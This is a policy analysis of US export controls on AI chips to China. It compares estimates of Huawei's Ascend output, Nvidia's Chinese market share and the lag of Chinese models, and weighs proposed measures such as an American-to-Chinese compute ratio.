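Epoch based the 2026 figure on how much memory Huawei can get, because that limits how many chips it can finish. The total includes three models. The 950PR uses ordinary memory instead of HBM and suits the early, calculation-heavy stage of answering a request. The 950DT has the same processor with faster memory. The older 910C relies on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 rule or obtained from smugglers.

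| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Power of one chip, in H100s | Total, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All three | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | About 880,000 |

The 0.51 comes from dividing the 950's roughly 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The 910C cannot do the same kind of 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, and Epoch's totals imply a ratio of about 0.79.

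By the same ratios, IDC's 572,000 chips would equal roughly 290,000 H100s if all were 950s (572,000 × 0.51) and 450,000 if all were 910Cs (572,000 × 0.79). At 0.59, the average for the year's expected mix, Huawei's six-month output comes to about 336,000 H100s, or some 140,000 Blackwells.

Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 would be less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. BIS approved about 880,000 H200-class chips for China up to May. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, China would have received at least as much compute as Huawei is expected to make in all of 2026.

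The Institute for Progress has an even lower estimate, which Feith cites in a piece for the Hudson Institute. It estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. Part of the difference is that the Institute for Progress compares Huawei with all American production, while Epoch compares it with Nvidia alone. Foreign parts may explain more of the difference. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate would use Chinese-made HBM, and these would have the computing power of about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

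Huawei used to depend even more on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through the company Sophgo, which hid that Huawei was the real customer.

### How good are Huawei's chips?

On paper, the 950 does arithmetic half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300, a Blackwell chip, is almost seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, which companies increasingly use to run models. Epoch expects the gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia moves to its next generation.

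Much of this comes from chipmaking equipment. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy EUV machines, and its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC will fit about 224 million into the same area on Nvidia's next chips.

Huawei compares better on memory and price. The 950DT reads data about as fast as an H100, and at an assumed price of $20,000, it offers the same memory speed per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. That matters to a company running trained models, because memory speed often limits them more than calculation speed does.

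However, Huawei's chips seem to fall further short in use. DeepSeek researchers concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, compared with about 79% based on its specifications. Epoch blames the software. It reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

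By April 2026 relations were better, and DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, cautions that "training" covers several stages, from the expensive first one, when a model learns from trillions of words or parts of words, to much lighter fine-tuning. Huawei did not specify which stage its chips handled. DePue's analysis suggests that DeepSeek began V4 on Blackwell chips, so Huawei's may have been used later.

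Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips with high-speed connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system due in late 2026 will link 8,192. In a system that large, distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Epoch says Huawei has not published the figures that would show how well the system works.

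Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch expects Huawei's total output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it can use only Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times that much memory in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei could do better if its engineers and Chinese AI companies improve the software together, as Nvidia has done with its customers. Huawei has also announced that it will release its next training chip, the 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

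### Has Nvidia really lost the Chinese market?

Jensen Huang says Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen from 95% to zero. IDC's figures, however, show Nvidia still in first place in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 chips and 34% of the market, ahead of Huawei's 28%. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

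Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 chips. Nvidia reported less than $0.9 billion of data-centre chip sales to China between February and July 2026. If those sales covered all the chips IDC counted, the average price would be about $1,300, whereas an H20 cost around $12,000. IDC therefore seems to count many chips that Nvidia does not record as data-centre sales to China. These could have been smuggled or come through other countries. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the banned B200 and B300.

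Huang is probably counting legal sales, while IDC is probably counting chips that reach Chinese users. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) repeats Huang's figure of zero and also cites the brokerage Bernstein, which put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8%. The gap between 66% and Huang's 95% suggests that he and Bernstein also define the market differently.

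Market share by number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were all H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100s, and Huawei would be well ahead with the equivalent of 336,000. If they were all H200s, Nvidia would have supplied twice as much computing power as Huawei. If many were smuggled Blackwells, its lead would be even larger.

The trend towards Chinese suppliers is clearer than the exact market shares. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments from a year earlier. Shipments of graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes, fell 26%, while shipments of other AI chips, nearly all Chinese, rose almost 80% and overtook those of graphics processors.

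### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind the best American ones on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). It also estimates that US developers have about 16 times as much compute for training, and that this should put them about 13 months ahead. It attributes the difference to Chinese distillation of American models. China has rejected American accusations of large-scale distillation.

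The gap looks smaller on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026, the leading American model scored 1,503 and the leading Chinese one 1,464. A 39-point gap implies that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The gap was as small as 5 points in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. Most people's questions are not hard enough to separate the best models, so Arena probably makes them look closer than they are.

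Specialised tests show a wider gap between American and Chinese models. A joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest American models on hacking tasks. Hacking is among the abilities that worry security officials most, and in June Washington briefly restricted the use of the US models that score highest on such tests.

A lag in months also measures only one kind of competition. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in machines than about reaching human-level AI first. He attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. If he is right, the controls have affected what Chinese companies try to build as well as how quickly they build it,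 but the lag would not show the effect on what they try to build.

The gap is much wider in revenue than in test scores. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free open models must explain some of this. Moonshot's waiting list for K3 suggests that a shortage of compute explains some of it too.

### Is there evidence of military use?

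Officials justified the first controls mainly by what China's military might do with the chips, but there is little public evidence of what the military has done with them. C4ADS searched Chinese government purchasing records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Sellers with no credentials supplied the chips, which were hidden inside contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.

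The records show who bought the chips but not how the buyers used them. A university with defence contracts could have bought them for civilian work, such as teaching medicine or studying the weather. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low, because it covers only six months and includes only documents that name the chips, and because military laboratories are unlikely to publish their most sensitive purchases.

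Some buyers may not need to import chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, noted in 2026 that foreign organisations barred from buying American chips could still rent them, ServerNews reports. The November rule restricts such rentals but still allows a data centre to rent out the equivalent of about 760 H100s, 13 times as many chips as C4ADS found in the purchasing records.

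Fifty-six chips would be far too few to train a leading model, but they could run a fairly large one. China's share of world compute is therefore a poor measure of its military's access to AI. Even if that share fell by half, the army could still get all the chips it needs by taking them from other users.

### Separating the controls from China's own plans

Much of what has happened since 2022 might have happened anyway. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for years, and American companies would have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected the five biggest American cloud companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The controls can explain some of that difference, because companies cannot spend money on chips they are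 not allowed to buy, but Chinese companies also have less revenue and get much less money from investors.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measure the direct effect of the rules. They collected the specifications of Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and compared the fastest controlled chip with the fastest one Chinese customers could buy. Loosening the rules cut the gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a reduction by a factor of 6.7, which is also how many times more powerful the H200 is than the H20.

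The study also found that the speed of Nvidia's best chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a gap of 23.6 times is roughly six and a half years of progress, and a gap of 3.54 times is about two and a half. These figures reflect only what the law allows. They leave out smuggling and renting, which give Chinese developers better chips, and Beijing's resistance to the H200, which leaves them with worse ones.

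The Institute for Progress's calculation also converts the advantage in compute into a lead in model quality. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. By the same arithmetic, a rule that took away a third of the compute Chinese developers can use for advanced training would set them back about two months. ChinaTalk's estimate for the November rule is three times as long, apparently because it measures the lead in compute rather than model quality. Neither calculation shows how much of the 16-fold advantage comes from the controls.

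Epoch's study of Huawei splits Nvidia's lead in total computing power into two factors: the supply of HBM and the computing power paired with each gigabyte of it. In 2026, Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a combined lead of nearly 200 times. By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, leaving a combined lead of about 100 times. Epoch attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls because they restrict both HBM and the machines needed to make denser processors. It does not estimate how far Huawei would have got with free access to both, and if Huawei could have bought from TSMC and Samsung, it might have had less reason to build up Chinese suppliers.

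Hugging Face bases its claim that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking on the timing of events, which makes the cause hard to identify. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, Beijing began steering buyers away from it in August, and Huawei's shipments nearly doubled over the following year. Either government's decision could have caused the increase, as could rising demand for AI chips everywhere.

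Some of the production that Hugging Face credits to the controls also depended on foreign parts, including Huawei's TSMC-made processors and stockpiled foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, as the ban approached. Epoch expects them to use up that supply in 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 will be a better test of Chinese factories' progress.

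## Why is there no agreed measure of success?

People who accept the same estimates of China's chips and models can still disagree about whether the controls work. Anthropic looks at how far Chinese models trail American ones, Nvidia at its sales in China, and Apple at the price of memory. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas warned that analysts who have not defined success will praise the controls one moment and condemn them the next, and will tend to measure whatever is easy to count.

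### Which measure goes with which goal

Officials have given several aims for the controls since 2022, and companies have added their own. Each aim suggests a different measure.

| Goal | Measure it implies | Who relies on it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep computing power from China's army | Restricted chips in military purchasing records | Authors of the 2022 rules, C4ADS | Secret purchases, and what buyers did with the chips |
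| Keep the largest possible lead in AI | Months between the best American and Chinese models | Anthropic, Institute for Progress | How much of the lead comes from the controls |
| Slow China's chip industry | Huawei's output and chip quality | BIS, Council on Foreign Relations | What the industry would have made without controls |
| Keep the world on American technology | Nvidia's share of chip sales | Nvidia, David Sacks | Whether customers could leave |
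| Serve American buyers first | Waiting times for chips in the US | Senator Banks, Microsoft, Amazon | Any effect on China |
| Win something in trade talks | Concessions from Beijing | Trump, Bessent | Whether Beijing would have conceded anyway |
| Keep open models available | Number and quality of models to download | Hugging Face, start-ups | Who else benefits from them |
| Get affordable parts | Memory prices | Apple, HP, Acer, Asus | How much of the price comes from AI demand |

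Dependence on American technology is especially hard to measure. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Louis-Vincent Gave of the research firm Gavekal compares Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, which is to hook customers and then have power over them. Market share measures how much customers buy, but not how much power the seller has over them. Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, yet Beijing began steering buyers away from it within months of the H20 ban. Washington can only find out how dependent foreign customers are by cutting them off, which also gives them a reason to switch suppliers.

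People can also reach opposite verdicts from the same facts. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) discusses a report on hundreds of attempts by Chinese military organisations to get advanced Nvidia chips. Many policymakers took the report as a reason to tighten the controls, whereas Castro thinks the strategy is backfiring. The attempts show that the Chinese military wants the chips, which both sides already believed.

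Some defenders judge the controls by cost instead. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes the argument that they work despite smuggling because they impose a "large differential cost" on China's AI development. It also covers the complaint that they speed up China's self-sufficiency. Both can be true, since a Chinese chipmaker that must rely on smuggled HBM has more reason to help CXMT improve.

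### Counting the effects of one sale

Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to Chinese companies. If it sold them 100,000, at about 15,800 TPP each, the chips would add 1.58 billion TPP, the computing power of 100,000 H100s or about 42,000 Blackwells. Epoch's estimates imply that China had roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the sale would increase its computing power by about 5%. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth a 13-month lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, that increase would shorten the American lead by about a week.

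The H200's price has to be inferred from that of the Blackwell B300. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress calculates that the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. The H200 reads data 60% as fast, so if a B300 costs $40,000, an H200 should cost about $24,000. At that price, the sale would bring in about $2.4 billion, as much as Nvidia earned from data-centre chips in China between August and October 2026. The 25% tariff could bring the US government up to $600 million.

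American buyers lose nothing if the H200s are already in a warehouse. If Nvidia has to make them, the 600,000 stacks of HBM they need could have gone into 75,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of about 2.7 billion. If production is limited by TSMC's capacity to make processors instead, the loss is nearer 50,000 B200s, because each B200 has two large processors and each H200 has one. Even Nvidia's gain is doubtful in a memory shortage, since it would earn more from the 75,000 B200s than from the H200s if each B200 sold for more than $32,000.

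Huawei's loss is the most uncertain. The Institute for Progress puts the H200's processing power about 32% above that of Huawei's 910C, so 100,000 H200s could replace at most about 132,000 910Cs. At 110,000 yuan each, those would cost about $2.1 billion. But Tom's Hardware reported in May that Huawei's planned output was expected to fall short of demand. If so, a customer who switched to Nvidia would free chips for another buyer. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* adds that Huawei could export the chips it no longer needed for Chinese customers.

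| Measure | Effect of selling 100,000 H200s | For the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in China | 5% more | Loss |
| Lead of American models | About a week shorter | Small loss |
| Nvidia's revenue | Up to $2.4 billion more | Gain if the chips had no other buyer |
| US government revenue | Up to $600 million more | Gain |
| Nvidia's share of chips shipped in China | From 34% to about 37% over six months | Gain |
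| Blackwells for other buyers | Between none and 75,000 fewer | Loss in a shortage |
| Huawei's orders | Between none and 132,000 fewer | Gain only if Huawei has chips to spare |

A Treasury official, an Nvidia investor and an American start-up waiting for chips could agree on every row and still disagree about the sale.

The number of chips matters too. When Trump announced the H200 decision, Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that selling millions would risk upending the AI race, while small, gradual sales used as leverage would have far less effect. By the same rough arithmetic, the 880,000 chips that BIS approved would shorten the American lead by almost two months, and 2 million would shorten it by more than three. Analysts also disagree on how many chips the January rule allows. Khawam estimates its limit, half of US sales, at nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, while others put it at up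 to 2 million.

### Four causes of disagreement

Even perfect data would not settle the whole dispute, because the goals conflict. In an August 2025 letter to Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, listed three objectives to balance: keeping China dependent on American hardware, protecting US chip companies and limiting China's AI. Selling China more chips helps with the first two but hinders the third. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, telling Huang that the race is "not simply about market share". Huang wants the world to build its AI on American technology, and market share is the obvious way to measure that.

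Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that the Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the first chip rule, and that a state fund had invested in its rival AMEC in 2015. Simple, older chips are the closest thing to a comparison group because US rules mostly don't restrict them. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half of the world's total. China was therefore expanding chip production where it faced few controls. But CSIS also reports that Chinese buyers of simple chips are switching to local suppliers partly because they fear future controls, so the controls affect the comparison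 group too.

Another standard is how long the controls delay China. According to American Action Forum, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, delayed its members' rivals but did not keep technology from them permanently. If the aim is delay, Huawei's progress alone does not prove that the chip controls have failed. But measuring the delay requires knowing when China would have made the same progress without the controls.

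People also judge the controls over different periods. In remarks prepared for a House interview on 1 December, reported in IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, Huang repeated his telecoms comparison and warned that a protected home market could help Huawei expand abroad and set rival standards. He is thinking about market share many years from now, so he can accept that China is short of chips today and still call the policy a mistake. Harithas also looks far ahead, but he expects China to struggle once a single model needs millions of chips, though he thinks it can match large American training runs for now by combining smuggled, modified and domestic ones. Because both predictions concern later years, the results of 2026 cannot show which is right.

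How soon AI will become decisive is a separate question. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), whether others can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. If superintelligence is a few years away, a one-year lead could matter more than any market share in 2036. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that many leaders of AI labs expect superintelligence in three to five years if larger models keep improving as they have.

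Opponents of strict controls often reject that forecast. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) criticises the Biden administration for assuming that superintelligence was imminent and treating the race like the one to build the atomic bomb. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that AI progress had plateaued, so it made sense to sell H200s instead of losing the top of the Chinese market. That premise lasted less than four months, until Washington decided that Anthropic's best models were dangerous enough to restrict.

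Fast AI progress strengthens the case for controls, but a lead built on chips is worth less if Chinese developers can copy American models quickly. The Institute for Progress finds that the American lead is only half as long as compute alone would predict, which suggests that Sullivan and Feldman's second question matters as much as their first.

### What does Huawei's growth prove?

Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China have nearly doubled in a year, and Huang sees this kind of growth as a sign that the controls are failing. In May he said that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei sells every chip it can make because Chinese companies cannot get enough chips of any kind.

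Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs is hard to reconcile with his estimate of a $50 billion market there, and it conflicts with what Chinese developers say. Khawam cites a January forecast by Alibaba's top AI scientist, who gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, mainly because they lack compute.

The two sides measure different things, and each is right about what it measures. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. But the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that the total computing power of Huawei's AI chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made 4 million chips that year. Huawei's sales can grow while it falls further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia is growing faster.

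If Huawei had mainly been serving customers who would rather have Nvidia's chips, its orders should have weakened when Nvidia delivered some H200s in autumn 2026. Yet Huawei sharply raised the price it was quoting for the 950DT that autumn, which a company losing many orders would be unlikely to do. Scarce HBM also pushed the price up, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it fits unmet demand better than a simple trade-off between Nvidia and Huawei. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had also ordered from both companies.

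This does not address Huang's worry about the next decade. A company that rewrites its software for Huawei in 2026 because it cannot get enough Nvidia chips may stay with Huawei even after the shortage ends. Nvidia's sales in China after the shortage would be a better test, provided Beijing lets Chinese companies choose between the two.

### The case for a compute ratio

One proposal is to judge the controls by the ratio of total American to total Chinese compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan make the fullest case for it in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). They estimate that the ratio is between 9:1 and 12:1, and would cap sales to keep it around 8:1 or 9:1. They would also allow sales only of American chips that match the best ones China makes in quantity.

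The main argument is that compute matters for most of the goals, because a country can use it to train models, run experiments, serve customers and support its army. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on how much compute a country has. On this view, a Chinese model that matches the best American one on a test matters less if China can run only a tenth as many copies.

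A ratio also addresses a weakness in limits on individual chips. Moolenaar warned Lutnick of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", meaning that China could buy so many weaker chips that their quality would hardly matter. A ratio includes legal imports, Huawei's output, smuggled chips and new data centres in the United States. It responds to changes in supply long before a model's test scores do, and distillation can distort those scores.

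It could also leave room for some sales. If the United States receives 72% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia should make in 2026, the same share as in recent years, it would get about 16.6 million, and at 10 to 1 China could add about 1.7 million. Huawei's expected output of 880,000 would leave roughly 780,000 for American sales, smuggled chips and other Chinese chipmakers combined. Nvidia could sell some chips, though probably far fewer than the nearly 880,000 that BIS approved. The government would also have a reason to catch smugglers, because each smuggled chip would use up room for a legal one.

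### Objections to the ratio

No one knows the ratio well enough to enforce it tightly. Epoch's figures suggest a ratio of about 7.6 to 1, with roughly 14.4 million H100 equivalents in the United States. Selling the 100,000 H200s would lower it to 7.2. But Epoch's 90% range for smuggled chips would by itself put the ratio anywhere from 5 to more than 9. That spread is about ten times the effect of the sale. Harithas projected a ratio of only about 3 to 1 for the end of 2025 because he counted chips regardless of their power.

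Estimates of the US lead also depend on the number format used to measure chip speed. The Institute for Progress expected the United States to get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China, depending on whether it counted Blackwell's 4-bit or 8-bit speed. That estimate leaves out smuggling and exports. Unlimited H200 sales to China would cut the US lead to between about 1.2 and 6.7 times.

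Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that officials will get the ratio wrong and advise them to decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. A cautious official would set a high ratio and block some harmless sales, while an official more worried about chipmakers would set a low ratio.

Although Harithas wants compute to be the main unit of measurement, he argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the Americans. The hypothetical sale lowers the ratio by 5%, but it would provide about ten times the computing power of the clusters that DePue estimates trained some of China's best recent models. A limit on the largest Chinese cluster would address this better, but clusters are easier to hide than national totals, and one developer can spread its training across several sites.

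ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects to adding up chips as if they were interchangeable. Huang had argued that China could simply connect four or ten times as many weaker chips because its energy is cheap. But memory, connections and software limit how well the chips work together, so a total based on specifications overstates Huawei's computing power.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute is the best single measure of the American lead in compute, because it captures what a limit on each chip misses. But it would not cover every goal. China's army can take the chips it needs from other users at almost any ratio, and the ratio doesn't measure which company's software programmers use. Nor can it be used to decide how much of the lead to give up for market share.

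### How could officials judge the controls better?

The easiest improvement would be to state a goal for each rule. Harithas calls for well-defined measures of success, and the newsletter Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* similarly says that the verdict on the controls could vary with the objectives and measures people choose. Moolenaar listed his objectives but did not say which should take priority when they conflict, and defenders of a rule with three goals can claim success if it meets any one of them.

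BIS gave no numbers in its reasons for the November rule on renting chips. A useful goal might have been a specific reduction, by a set date, in the roughly 1 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. The monthly reports that BIS requires from some suppliers would help it measure progress. But a precise target would also show Beijing what Washington will tolerate, and an administration that trades chips for concessions may prefer to keep its goal vague.

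Published indicators would help with facts that officials now dispute in private. Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. A December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that the H200 decision took into account estimates of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch now expects 430,000. If officials relied on the higher forecast, they overestimated the competition that H200 sales were supposed to weaken.

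Moolenaar's SCALE Act would require the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence to publish and regularly update measures of China's AI hardware, including processing power, connection speed and memory, according to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026). The bill would allow sales of chips up to 110% as powerful as those China can make in quantity. By default, BIS would deny any sale that took Chinese and other adversaries' hardware above 5% of the American total.

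At that limit, the bill would block almost everything at first. Every estimate of the ratio above puts China's stock well over 5% of America's, and the H200 is about 32% more powerful than the 910C. Moolenaar had proposed a 10% cap in his letter eight months earlier. Neither limit came with a calculation of how much Chinese compute would be dangerous. Publishing indicators would make this gap easier to see, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

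Officials would also have to rely on data that Beijing can distort. Harithas expects China to hide both its weaknesses and its strengths, and thinks the United States may discover major advances a year or two late. The SCALE Act counts only chips that China makes in quantity, which should stop Huawei from raising the limit with a few advanced prototypes.

The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to setting a review date. Khawam argues that the waiting period before BIS may change its limits would keep the rules in place long enough for Congress to evaluate the results. But no one would have to publish an evaluation when the period ended. BIS could also lack a baseline if it did not record Chinese compute, Huawei's prices and American waiting times before the law took effect.

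Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that if an annual estimate is wrong, officials could mistakenly approve or block a year's orders, and any approved chips would stay in use for several years. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips that China imported before the October 2023 rules. A review could therefore update the indicators every few months but wait two or three years before judging a rule's effect on models.
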